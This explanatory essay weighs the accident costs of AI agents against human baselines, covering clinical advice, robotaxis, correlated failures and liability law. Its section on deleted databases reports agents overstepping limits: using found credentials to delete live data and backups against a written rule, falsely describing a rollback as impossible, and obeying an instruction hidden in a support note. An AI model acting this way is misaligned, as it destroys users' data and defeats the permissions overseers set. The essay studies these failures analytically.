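Doctors who had access to GPT-5.4 scored higher than doctors who used only conventional resources, but lower than leading AI models working alone. This is evidence against the idea that AI mistakes are generally costlier. It isn't conclusive, because the combined score also reflects useful advice and doesn't show how often the doctors made severe errors. A busy doctor might also lose points for not writing down a routine test that they would order in practice. The AI systems also only gave advice, which a doctor would normally read before a patient received any treatment, whereas an agent may act before anyone can object.

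*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* also graded the harm of people's and models' answers on the same scale, using written cases from Kenya. Clinicians averaged 3.16 for limiting the extent of possible harm, while the models scored above 4.25, with higher scores being safer. The models included OpenAI's o3, which is now old.

Hospital records provide some evidence in the other direction. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) compared doctors' records of 256 poisoning cases with records by GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek. Two of the doctors' records contained potentially serious errors, compared with five by GPT-5.1 and eight by DeepSeek. The paper reports this difference as statistically significant (p = 0.02), but a standard chi-square test on the same counts gives a p-value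 of about 0.16. The doctors may be safer, but 15 records with such errors are too few to show it.

Comparisons of people and machines depend on grading both by the same standard. *One note in three* (2026) examined clinic notes written by three AI products and found that the share with a flagged error rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. A strict review of AI notes and a lenient review of doctors' notes could therefore show a large difference in error rates even if the notes were equally accurate.

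### Deleted databases and files

In April 2026, Cursor, a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026).

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) describes an agent that was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when a credential didn't match. The agent found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database.

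Several protections were missing. The token allowed far more than the task required, and PocketOS kept backups on the same volume, so the agent deleted them too. The hosting provider, Railway, carried out the deletion immediately. The agent had a written rule against destructive actions without permission but broke it.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, first said that three months of reservations were gone. Railway recovered the data from its own backups about two days after the deletion, and later changed its system to delay deletions. The gross accident cost is therefore mostly the outage and the recovery work, not the value of the whole database. Early news reports of such cases can easily overstate the loss.

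The agent also produced what Crane called a written confession, listing the rules it had broken. This is weak evidence of why it deleted the volume, since a language model can write a convincing explanation afterwards even if it doesn't match what happened. The deletion was an accident by the definition used here, because the agent seems to have been trying to fix the problem it was working on.

In a similar but smaller case in November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had Claude renumber some pages, and it deleted a year of lecture notes and his current syllabus, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages*. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox. Renumbering pages requires permission to edit files but not to delete them, so a narrower permission might have prevented the loss. The deletion of the Swedish television edit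 described earlier may have done more damage, because reports describe months of lost work.

### Similar mistakes by people

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a code-hosting company, was trying to fix a standby database server and meant to empty a folder on it, but ran the command on the main server instead. According to GitLab, the engineer noticed and stopped the command within a second or two, but only about 4.5 GB of roughly 300 GB was left. So a person's ability to notice a mistake and stop it gives little protection when a computer carries it out at full speed.

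GitLab then discovered that its regular backups had been failing and that nobody had received the warnings. It restored the site from a copy the engineer happened to have made about six hours earlier. It permanently lost the database changes made after that copy, affecting about 5,000 projects and 700 new user accounts.

| Case | Mistake | How the data came back |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, SaaStr, July 2025 | Deleted the live database during a freeze on changes | The platform's rollback, which the agent had described as impossible |
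| Agent, DataTalks.Club, February 2026 | Deleted the live database and its automatic backups while working from an outdated file | A copy held by Amazon's support team, a day later |
| Agent, PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted the volume holding the live database and its backups | The hosting provider's own backups |
| Agent, law professor, reported November 2026 | Deleted lecture notes and a syllabus | Dropbox |
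| Engineer, GitLab, January 2017 | Emptied the wrong server | A copy made by chance, missing about six hours of changes |

In this small group, the human mistake caused more permanent data loss than any of the four agent mistakes, but this was due more to GitLab's backups than to the fact that a person made the mistake.

People can also cause expensive outages without deleting any data. On 28 February 2017, an Amazon engineer trying to take a few servers offline in S3, the company's storage service, mistyped part of the command and removed many more. S3 and many of the websites that relied on it took about four hours to recover. Cyence, a firm that modelled cyber risk, estimated that the outage cost S&P 500 companies about $150 million. Amazon then changed its tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse to go below a safe minimum. Railway's delay on deletions, introduced nine years later,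 was a similar fix.

### Amazon's argument about Kiro

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption to a cloud service in December 2025 by deleting and recreating the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer's role had the wrong access permissions and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It added that the interruption affected only one service, which customers use to track their costs, in one region.

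Amazon is right that a person could have made this mistake, as its own S3 outage shows, but agents may still add risk. To calculate the net accident cost, we need to know how often people would have made the same mistake.

Suppose an agent wrongly deletes a live environment once in every 10,000 changes and an engineer does so once in every 100,000. If each deletion costs $50,000, the agent's deletions cost an average of $5 per change and the engineer's cost 50 cents. The agent therefore adds $4.50 to the average cost of a change, even though a person could have made all the same mistakes. If the rates were reversed, the agent would save $4.50 per change.

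The excessive permissions don't settle the question either. Many employees have more access than they need and never do damage with it. An engineer with the same permissions might have tried a smaller repair first, in which case the outage required both the permissions and Kiro's choice of action. But engineers do rebuild broken environments from scratch, and an engineer who believed nobody was using this environment might have done what Kiro did.

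Amazon could help settle this by publishing how many comparable changes Kiro and its engineers had each made with that level of access, and how many of those changes had caused an interruption. Without those numbers, Amazon's reply is a reasonable defence against the claim that only an AI could have made this mistake, but weak evidence that Kiro is as safe as an engineer.

Amazon also said it had begun requiring peer review for access to live systems. The reviewers' time counts against agents in this comparison only if engineers' own work wouldn't have needed the same review.

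### Why the cases don't give a rate

These cases give some idea of how severe mistakes can be, but like the incident databases, they don't measure exposure. Nobody appears to publish how many sessions ended without harm, either for agents with access to live databases or for people with the same access.

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security software, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. The accident rate depends on how many comparable sessions agents worked in. It would be one case in about 53,000 sessions if there were 10 million, and one in about 5.3 million if there were a billion. Either rate would be too low if most victims didn't report the damage, which seems likely, since few companies want customers to know that they lost a database.

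The severity estimates are also biased. A deleted database can become international news, while a deleted test folder is rarely reported outside the office, so the average reported case is probably much worse than the average accident. Reporters may also have become more interested in deletions by agents than in deletions by people, and an administrator who wiped a car rental database in 2026 would probably get little coverage.

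AI developers and large employers can more easily calculate an error rate because they have session records. Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops* reports that Anthropic has disclosed a series of incidents involving Claude, including one in which Claude submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police. This list would be much more informative with the number of sessions in which Claude could have done something similar.

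A company could also collect its own data, but it would need about 30,000 sessions without a destructive mistake to be 95% confident that an agent causes fewer than one in 10,000 sessions. It would need a similar number of sessions by its own staff to establish the human baseline, and few small companies have that many.

### What decides the damage

Kaya and colleagues tested what happens after someone has made a mistake. They develop a database tool, so they have some commercial interest in the subject, but they registered their main hypotheses in advance and published their records.

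In the first part of the study, a script rather than an AI model carried out up to 22 typical mistakes on four widely used database systems. The mistakes included deleting a table, changing every row by accident and running a test-data clean-up on live data.

| Database system | Mistakes that caused permanent loss without a backup | With a basic backup |
|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | 17 of 21 | None |
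| MySQL | 18 of 21 | None |
| MariaDB | 18 of 21 | None |
| SQLite | 15 of 17 | None |

These results apply to people as much as to agents, because the database handles a command the same way whoever sends it. But the conditions were ideal for the backups, which were made just after the data was loaded, with no useful work done between the backup and the mistake. Real backups can be old, incomplete or, as at GitLab, broken.

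Restricting the account to routine work, such as adding, editing and deleting rows, helped less consistently. In the three systems that support such restrictions, it blocked every attempt to delete a whole table, but only a quarter of the mass deletions of rows and none of the accidental mass edits. It also failed to stop the clean-up that ran on live data instead of test data, which resembles GitLab's mistake, in which an authorised person took a permitted action in the wrong place.

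#### The same systems with agents

The second part tested agents running on six small AI models in 9,468 trials across nine database systems. The tasks contained hazards, such as an instruction to free up disk space or to tidy a database. The researchers made no backups, so lost data could be recovered only if the system itself kept a copy.

With default permissions, the four main models permanently lost protected data in about 15% of trials on MySQL and SQLite, and in none of the 432 trials on Cassandra. The agents also destroyed protected data in 62 of the Cassandra trials, but Cassandra automatically saves a copy before it empties or deletes a table, and the researchers recovered everything from those copies.

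In more than half of the trials with permanent losses (215 of 392), the only loss was a backup copy of the orders table, and the original survived. In most of these, the agent's instructions were to remove everything that wasn't on a list, and the backup wasn't on it. A new employee might well have followed that instruction too.

The next table leaves those trials out and shows how often agents lost original data with and without the restricted permissions.

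| Database system | Default permissions | Restricted permissions |
|---|---|---|
| Valkey | 11.1% | 0% |
| Kafka | 3.2% | 0% |
| MySQL | 7.2% | 6.7% |
| PostgreSQL | 4.9% | 4.9% |

The restrictions worked on Valkey and Kafka because they blocked the commands that had caused most of the losses. On MySQL and PostgreSQL, agents could still delete individual rows, and sometimes did so after the system blocked them from deleting a whole table. Between a third and a little over half of the original-data losses on those two systems were closer to misuse than to accidents, because the agents were obeying an instruction the researchers had hidden in a customer support note.

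The rate of permanent loss also varied by model, from 3.0% for the safest of the four main models to 16.8% for the worst with the default permissions. The models were all small enough to run on one laptop, so these rates shouldn't be applied to leading agents. They also shouldn't be compared with people's, because nobody gave the same tasks to human administrators. Leading models probably make fewer such mistakes, judging by the office tasks that Styles and Miller used, but the PocketOS agent ran on a leading model of its time.

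Something close to the PocketOS incident also happened with some of the small models. The researchers had left an administrator's password in the database. In trials with restricted permissions, agents came across the password 106 times and used it 24 times, mostly to complete a change they had been asked to make but didn't have permission for. Restricting an agent's account therefore does little good if the agent can find the password to a more powerful one.

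An agent that doesn't report its mistake can turn a recoverable loss into a permanent one. At least a fifth of the damaging trials ended without a usable report from the agent, usually because it reached its step limit before writing one. ClickHouse, another of the systems, can by default restore a deleted table for only eight minutes, so a deletion discovered the next morning can't be undone that way.

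Backups reduce the cost of both agents' and people's mistakes, so they can shrink the net cost of using an agent even if the agent is no more careful. Suppose a database would cost $1 million to recreate, and that agents destroy it once in 10,000 sessions and people once in 40,000. Without a backup, the expected loss per session is $100 for an agent and $25 for a person, a net cost of $75. If restoring the database from a backup costs $20,000 and works 99% of the time, the net cost falls to about $2.25.

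| Expected cost per session | Agent | Person | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backup | $100.00 | $25.00 | $75.00 |
| Backup that works 99% of the time | $2.98 | $0.75 | $2.23 |

The agent is four times as dangerous as the person in both rows. With a backup, though, it would need to save only about $2.23 of work per session to offset the extra accidents, which is about three minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour.

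## Can a lower error rate still produce more total harm?

An agent that makes fewer mistakes per task can still do more total damage if it does enough extra work. Waymo's cars have probably reduced injuries overall, but by less than the reduction of 840 crashes in the company's comparison suggests, because some of their miles did not replace human driving. Many copies of an agent can also fail at once, a risk that a low average error rate may not reflect.

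### More work at a lower error rate

The invoice company's agent gets 0.6% of invoices wrong, compared with 1% for the clerks. Suppose the agent makes invoicing so cheap that the company starts accepting small orders it used to turn away, and its volume rises from one million invoices a year to three million. The agent would then make 18,000 errors a year, costing $3.6 million.

| | Invoices | Cost of agent's errors | Cost of clerks' errors avoided | Net accident cost |
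|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work the clerks used to do | 1 million | $1.2 million | $2.0 million | −$0.8 million |
| Added work | 2 million | $2.4 million | None | +$2.4 million |
| Total | 3 million | $3.6 million | $2.0 million | +$1.6 million |

The agent's accidents cost more in total than the clerks' did once the volume passes about 1.67 million invoices. Rehiring the clerks to process all three million invoices would raise losses further, to $6.0 million. To get losses back below $2.0 million, the company would have to process fewer invoices or make the agent more accurate.

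The table leaves out the value of the added work. Each added invoice has an expected accident cost of $1.20 (0.6% of $200). If each one earns the company $3 after running costs, the two million added invoices bring in $6 million and cause $2.4 million in errors, so the expansion looks worthwhile.

The company should count that $6 million when deciding whether to expand, but should not subtract it from the accident total. The company receives the profit, while suppliers who are paid late or not at all bear some of the losses. If the company subtracted its profit from its accident cost, it could report a negative figure in a year when its suppliers lost more money than ever. But if it left the profit out of the decision to expand, almost any growing business would look harmful.

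#### Shavell on care and activity

Accident totals depend on how much of an activity people do as well as on how carefully they do it. The legal economist Steven Shavell built this into a theory of liability. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, judged legal rules by the benefits people get from their activities, minus the cost of accidents and of preventing them. In a simple version of the model:

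Social value = benefit of the activity − units of activity × (cost of care per unit + accident probability × harm)

Under a negligence rule, an injurer who took reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen. The rule encourages care, but it gives a careful injurer no reason to do less of the activity. Strict liability makes injurers pay whether or not they were careful. According to *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, drivers who must pay for pedestrians' injuries will drive only when the trip is worth more to them than the expected payments.

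Suppose processing one more invoice earns the company $1 but costs suppliers an expected $1.20 in errors. Under negligence, a company that has tested its agent properly doesn't have to pay for those errors, so it will process the invoice, even though the company and its suppliers together lose an expected 20 cents. Under strict liability, the company would have to pay the $1.20 itself, so it won't process the invoice.

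US courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both uncommon and highly dangerous even with reasonable care. Shavell (2018) argues that requiring the activity to be uncommon is a serious mistake because it exempts every common dangerous activity. This requirement would suit AI agents especially badly, since their total harm grows as they become more common. But product liability law may cover some agent accidents caused by software defects.

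### Do robotaxis replace driving or add to it?

Waymo's comparison (0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers) assumes that every robotaxi mile replaces a human-driven mile. If only some do, the effect is:

Change in injury crashes per million robotaxi miles = 0.67 − (share of miles that replace human driving × 3.77)

The result is zero when the share is about 18% (0.67 / 3.77). Below that, robotaxis add injury crashes even though they drive much more safely than people. The threshold is higher if they replace safer-than-average drivers. By the earlier estimate, sober people in newer cars with driver assistance would have had roughly 290 injury crashes over Waymo's mileage, which raises the threshold to about 62%.

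Waymo answers this objection in its published questions and answers, stating that its service would have to increase total driving by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes, which it calls unrealistic. That claim is mistaken, or at least badly worded. For crashes to increase, more than about 80% of Waymo's own miles would have to replace no human driving.

The effect on total injuries depends on how much human driving robotaxis replace. Suppose people in a city drive a billion miles a year and have 3,770 injury crashes. Robotaxis then add 100 million miles but replace only 10 million human ones. Total driving rises by just 9%, but injury crashes still rise, to about 3,799. If robotaxis replaced all human driving, total mileage could grow to more than five times its old level before injury crashes increased.

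#### What passengers would otherwise have done

There seems to be no public survey of how robotaxi passengers would otherwise have travelled. The nearest substitute is a survey of Uber and Lyft passengers in California from 2018 and 2019. *Barriers to Reducing the Carbon Footprint of Transportation Part 1* (Giller, Compostella and colleagues, 2024) analyses what they would have done if such services didn't exist. Across 7,333 trips, passengers would have used public transport for about 30% and stayed at home for 5.8%. In a separate analysis of commuters, 28% of trips would have been by taxi and 19% in the passenger's own car.

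These are shares of trips, but the formula uses miles, and robotaxis drive many of their miles empty. Waymo's cars carried a passenger for only about 54% of their California miles from August 2023 to December 2025, according to Abdelhalim's *Millions of Trips, “Waymo” Empty Miles*. The share was about 52% in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Human ride-hailing drivers also drive empty for more than 40% of their miles, according to an earlier estimate that Abdelhalim cites.

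The next table combines these numbers, using the 52% for Waymo and 40% empty miles for taxis and Uber. It assumes that trips are equally long whatever they replace, and it applies California's empty mileage to all of Waymo's cities.

| What Waymo's passengers would otherwise have done | Human-driven miles replaced per 100 Waymo miles | Net injury crashes over 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's comparison, mile for mile | 100 | −840 |
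| All taken an Uber or taxi | 87 | about −710 |
| Same mix as the California commuters | 34 | about −170 |
| Break-even | 18 | 0 |
| None travelled by car | 0 | about +180 |

The third row is a pessimistic case, because the survey asked people to imagine that Uber and Lyft didn't exist. A Waymo passenger can still call an Uber, and many presumably would. So the true figure is probably between −170 and −710, if Waymo's crash rates are right and the drivers it replaces are about average.

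#### Evidence that robotaxis add trips

Several sources suggest that robotaxis expand the market instead of just taking rides from human drivers. *Beyond Automation* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an Asian ride-hailing platform where real-time availability decided whether customers willing to take either kind of car got a robotaxi. Those who got one later took 23.2% more rides a week in total and 10.2% more ordinary rides, counting only requests that excluded robotaxis. Some of the increase came from customers switching from rival apps, but rides also increased among customers who used only one platform.

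US data show a similar pattern but are weaker evidence of cause. According to YipitData's *Uber Riders Who Adopted Waymo Grew Total Rideshare Trips 11.0%* (2026), 268 Uber customers who started using Waymo's app in late 2025 took 11.0% more rides across Uber, Lyft and Waymo in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Their Uber trips fell by 13.8%, only slightly more than the 13.2% drop among people who never used Waymo. The Waymo users had chosen to try it and were already unusually heavy Uber users, so they may have been planning to travel more anyway.

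Uber told investors much the same (Streetsblog, *Waymo Means Way Mo’ Cars, According To Uber Docs*, 2026), though it has an obvious reason to reassure shareholders that Waymo isn't taking its customers. In Los Angeles, Gridwise found that ride-hailing drivers had been working and earning less since Waymo arrived (Tidmarsh, *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers*, 2026). Waymo may be displacing them, but YipitData's figures, which include Los Angeles, show that Uber trips also fell among people who never used Waymo. This suggests that something else was also reducing demand.

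None of this shows how much extra driving robotaxis cause. A new ride-hailing trip may replace a trip in the passenger's own car, and a Waymo policy manager quoted by Streetsblog described the service as an alternative to personal car use. Neither Shen and colleagues nor YipitData could see the trips that riders stopped making by car, bus or bicycle.

Empty driving can also add mileage without new passengers. Streetsblog (2026) describes a New York report that found replacing human-driven ride-hailing cars one for one with robotaxis would increase traffic, because robotaxis drive empty more. If 2,000 robotaxis arrived and replaced no taxi trips, they would add 293,800 miles a day. At Waymo's crash rate elsewhere, that would mean about 72 more injury crashes a year.

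In California, Waymo's mileage rose by 18% between the second and third quarters of 2026 while its rides fell by 3%, according to Hubbard. Its reported collisions, most of them probably minor, fell from 291 to 201, a drop per ride as well as per mile. But if the crash rate per mile had stayed constant, crashes per ride would have risen by about 22%, and a company that tracked only its rate per mile could have missed the increase.

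Extra driving is a much smaller problem if robotaxis eventually replace most human drivers. *Self-driving vehicles could widen access while adding traffic* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that a 2026 review of 195 estimates found automated vehicles increase vehicle miles by 5.95% on average. If all driving became automated at Waymo's current crash rate and total mileage rose by that much, injury crashes would fall by 81% instead of 82%. The risk of a net increase in injury crashes is greatest early on, when robotaxis might mainly attract people who would have taken a bus.

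The added trips also have value, especially to people who can't drive. In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo drove about 8.2 miles for each ride in California, including empty miles. At 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, there would be about one injury crash for every 180,000 rides. If the average injury crash cost $200,000, an invented figure, the accident cost of each added ride would be about $1.10. Most passengers would probably still take the ride if the fare included that amount. Shavell's argument implies that the fare is more likely to include it if the company has to pay for the injuries.

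### When many copies fail together

People who do the same job mostly make their mistakes separately, but copies of an agent can share a defect that makes them all fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an agent's mistake. Their combined expected loss is $10 million a year, whether the failures are independent or shared.

| | Independent failures | One shared failure |
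|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per year | $10 million | $10 million |
| Chance of a year with no loss | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance of losing more than $20 million in a year | about 0.15% | 1% |
| Loss when a shared failure happens | Not applicable | $1 billion |

An insurer covering all 1,000 firms could hold $20 million and pay every claim in nearly every year if the failures were independent. If the firms shared a single failure, the insurer would pay nothing in most years and go bankrupt in the year it happened. The agents' net accident cost would be the same in both cases, so the insurer can't use that figure alone to decide how much money to hold.

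The expected loss stays at $10 million only if each firm loses the same amount when all the firms fail together as when it fails alone. Each may lose more in a shared failure, because they all need the same repair staff at once. If this doubled the loss per firm, the expected loss would double to $20 million.

#### CrowdStrike

Ordinary software written by people can fail in the same way. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers that ran its software, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers couldn't restart properly and staff had to repair them by hand. The outage insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion.

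The human baseline therefore includes some shared faults too. A thousand clerks can all make the same tax error because their employers bought the same accounting program. A net comparison should count only the shared risk that agents add to that baseline.

Releasing an update in stages limits the damage. If the supplier sent each update to 10 of the 1,000 firms first and caught the defect there, a shared failure would cost $10 million instead of $1 billion. This works well for a defect that crashes computers within minutes, but less well for one that appears only in an unusual situation, which may not come up until every firm has the update.

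#### Waymo's recalls and the freeway ban

Waymo's first recall followed two crashes caused by a fault the cars shared. In December 2023, one of its cars in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an odd angle, and a few minutes later a second Waymo hit the same truck. Both cars had wrongly predicted how the truck would move. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated the software across its fleet.

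Shared software also has an advantage here, because one correction reached every car, whereas human drivers would have to be taught about badly towed trucks one at a time. But a single correction doesn't always work, as Waymo's December 2025 recall over stopped school buses showed.

In November 2026, all of Waymo's freeway rides stopped because of a fault that its cars were suspected to share. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned its driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, after three of them entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones despite earlier corrective action. In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic.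 Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

A shared fault would explain why three cars entered the same closure, but human drivers also follow each other past badly placed cones. The DMV has not published a comparison of how often Waymo's cars and human drivers do this. Crash rates can't settle the question either, because these incidents are not included in Waymo's crash count.

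The response also affected the whole fleet. Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, and it stopped them everywhere, including in states that the ban didn't cover (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second halt of 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). When three human drivers enter a construction site, police can fine those three, but other drivers can still use the freeway.

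Halting freeway service to prevent accidents also means losing rides. Hubbard found that Waymo's California rides rose by about 24% from their July and August average to September, after the company resumed freeway driving at the end of July, though he notes other possible causes for the changes in its service. Some people who can't take a Waymo on the freeway will drive or call an Uber instead, so a halt also leads to accidents by human drivers. We don't know whether a halt makes freeways safer or more dangerous, because Waymo hasn't published a freeway crash rate.

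Waymo's 271 million miles are also much weaker evidence about faults shared by the whole fleet than about ordinary crashes. A bad update could affect every car on the same day, so the number of updates or years is a better measure of exposure than the number of miles. Waymo has offered driverless rides to the public since October 2020. If the yearly chance of a fleet-wide failure with many injuries were constant, six years without one would rule out only a chance above 39% a year, at 95% confidence. The real chance is surely much lower, but the evidence for that has to come from testing and from how Waymo releases its updates.

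#### Different models, same mistakes

Using agents from several developers may protect a company from shared faults less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models that each picked a wrong answer at random would agree only a third of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different developers.

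Some of that agreement may come from the questions, since people also choose tempting wrong answers. The finding therefore doesn't show that models are more alike than two clerks with the same training. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before.

Shared errors matter a lot when one agent checks another's work. Suppose the invoice agent gets 6,000 of a million invoices wrong (0.6%) and a second agent catches 90% of those errors, leaving 600. If the second agent would make half of those errors itself, and so never catches them, but catches 90% of the rest, 3,300 remain. Testing the second agent on randomly chosen errors, rather than on the first agent's own, would not reveal the problem.

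### Errors that reviewers miss

Human reviewers may also catch fewer errors when they are told that an AI "employee" did the work. The consultancy Boston Consulting Group gave more than 1,200 human resources and finance professionals the same document containing several errors. It told one group that a human employee had written the document, another that an AI tool had, and a third that a named AI "employee" had. The third group found fewer errors, according to *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026).

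Because every group read the same document, the difference must come from either the label or chance. People in the third group also felt less accountable and were more likely to blame the AI for a mistake. They more often wanted a colleague to recheck the document. A second check might catch some of the missed errors, but it adds to the cost of supervision.

Rogelberg doesn't report how many fewer errors the third group found, so the cost to a company is hard to estimate. In the earlier supervision example, the agent got 0.9% of a million invoices wrong and reviewers caught a third of the errors. If they caught only a quarter because the agent had a human-sounding name, 750 more errors would get through, costing $150,000 a year. The company could avoid that cost by calling the agent a tool. Nearly a third of managers in BCG's survey presented AI as a teammate or employee, so this mistake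 may be common.

Another common claim, which the BCG experiment doesn't test, is that AI errors are harder to catch than human ones because they are stranger. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made a version of this argument in IEEE Spectrum in 2025. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know or when they are tired, and employers have learned to check for those mistakes. Language models can fail at an easy task just after succeeding at a hard one, and sound equally confident about both.

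A strange error can be easy to spot. A reviewer would notice a $9 billion bill for printer paper straight away. The amounts an agent invented when it couldn't read scanned bills, described in the previous section, were dangerous because they looked normal.

The claim is more convincing when it concerns where errors occur. Suppose 60% of the clerks' errors are in the 10% of invoices that come from new or foreign suppliers. A reviewer who checks only those invoices can catch up to 60% of the errors. If the agent's errors are spread evenly, the same check catches at most 10% of them, and the reviewer would have to read six times as many invoices to catch 60%. A company that kept its old checks after switching to the agent could therefore let more errors through even though the agent made fewer.

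Researchers could test this by giving reviewers unlabelled documents that contain real errors by people and by agents, with similar amounts of money at stake. Until someone does, a company can check a random sample of its own agent's invoices to see where the errors are. They may be concentrated, for instance in the invoices of one supplier whose layout the agent misreads every time. That supplier would probably complain within a month, and a single correction would fix all of its invoices.

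## Should harm done by an agent be offset against harm it prevents?

Offsetting makes sense when deciding whether to use an agent, because the effect of that decision is the difference between the agent's accidents and the ones people would have had. It makes much less sense when deciding how much to pay someone the agent has injured, because a pedestrian's hospital bill is the same however many other crashes the agent prevented. Much of the disagreement about offsetting comes from applying one answer to both decisions.

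### The case for offsetting

Every country that allows cars accepts that some people will die in them. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi called this kind of choice the "decision for accidents" in a 1965 article. He pointed out that nearly all societies permit activities that are certain to cause some accidents, because the activities are valuable enough. His 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents* gave accident law the aim of minimising a sum:

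Total cost = cost of accidents + cost of preventing accidents

The invoice company can apply this to its three options. The last is the fix that would halve the agent's errors for $300,000 a year.

| | Accident cost | Cost of the fix | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | $2.0 million | None | $2.0 million |
| Agent | $1.2 million | None | $1.2 million |
| Agent with the fix | $0.6 million | $0.3 million | $0.9 million |

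The total is lowest if the company keeps the agent and pays for the fix. Calabresi's aim supports offsetting when the choice is between human workers and agents, but it gives a company no reason to stop improving an agent once it is safer than the workers.

The German government's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) took a similar position on driverless cars. It concluded that the authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to do less harm than human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". If the balance is positive, the commission did not regard technically unavoidable risks as a reason to keep the cars off the road.

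#### The RAND model

RAND, a US research organisation, tried to estimate how many people would die if regulators waited for better automated cars. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates road deaths each year with and without automated cars. The user has to supply the important assumptions, including how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve and how quickly they spread.

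RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) uses 500 scenarios to compare allowing autonomous cars when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Year they reach about 90% better | 2035 | 2040 |
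| Year they drive 80% of US miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in every scenario, and in the short run in most of them.

The 10% advantage accounts for very little of this result. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016. If cars that were 10% safer did 5% of the driving, they would save about 185 lives a year. Cars that were 90% safer and did 80% of the driving would save about 26,600. Early sales help mainly by making most driving automated and much safer sooner.

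The size of the benefit therefore depends on how long regulators would have to wait for a much safer car. RAND's full report, *The Enemy of Good*, found that waiting might cause no extra deaths if the cars improved quickly without widespread use, but judged this implausible. Waymo's record suggests it was more plausible than RAND thought. By June 2026, Waymo's driverless cars had covered less than a ten-thousandth of the distance Americans drive in a year, yet their injury-crash rate was already 82% below the human rate. A rule demanding a 75% improvement would probably not have delayed Waymo for 20 years. But Waymo runs taxis in selected areas, which is easier than selling a car that must work wherever its owner goes, and its evidence on deaths is still limited.

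#### The risk of a backlash

Early crashes could also turn the public against the technology. Groves, one of the two researchers, warned in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* that if people weren't ready for deaths involving the first cars, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". The report concludes that allowing cars only slightly better than the average driver may be too permissive, and that a middle ground may save the most lives, according to the extract in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

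Waiting for a safer car is justified only if it reduces the risk of a backlash enough to make up for the delay. As a rough calculation, suppose the wait is five years and a backlash would stop the technology for 20 years. Waiting loses five years for certain and saves 20 years multiplied by the reduction in the chance of a backlash, so that chance must fall by more than 25 percentage points (5 / 20). This assumes that about the same number of lives would be lost in each year of delay.

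Nothing like a 20-year halt has happened so far. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and Cruise stopped its driverless service after the dragging in 2023, but other companies carried on. Those fleets were small, though, and a single bad update that killed dozens of people might produce a different reaction.

RAND also disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a company developing driverless vehicles, and said this did not influence the work. Anyone can test the conclusion by changing the model's assumptions.

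### How much safer do people want machines to be?

A study in the journal *Risk Analysis* asked people what risk they would accept and found that they wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones (Claims Journal, 2018). *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) suggests that even this level may only be tolerable, since the same research found that a broadly acceptable car would have to be about a hundred times as safe as a human-driven one.

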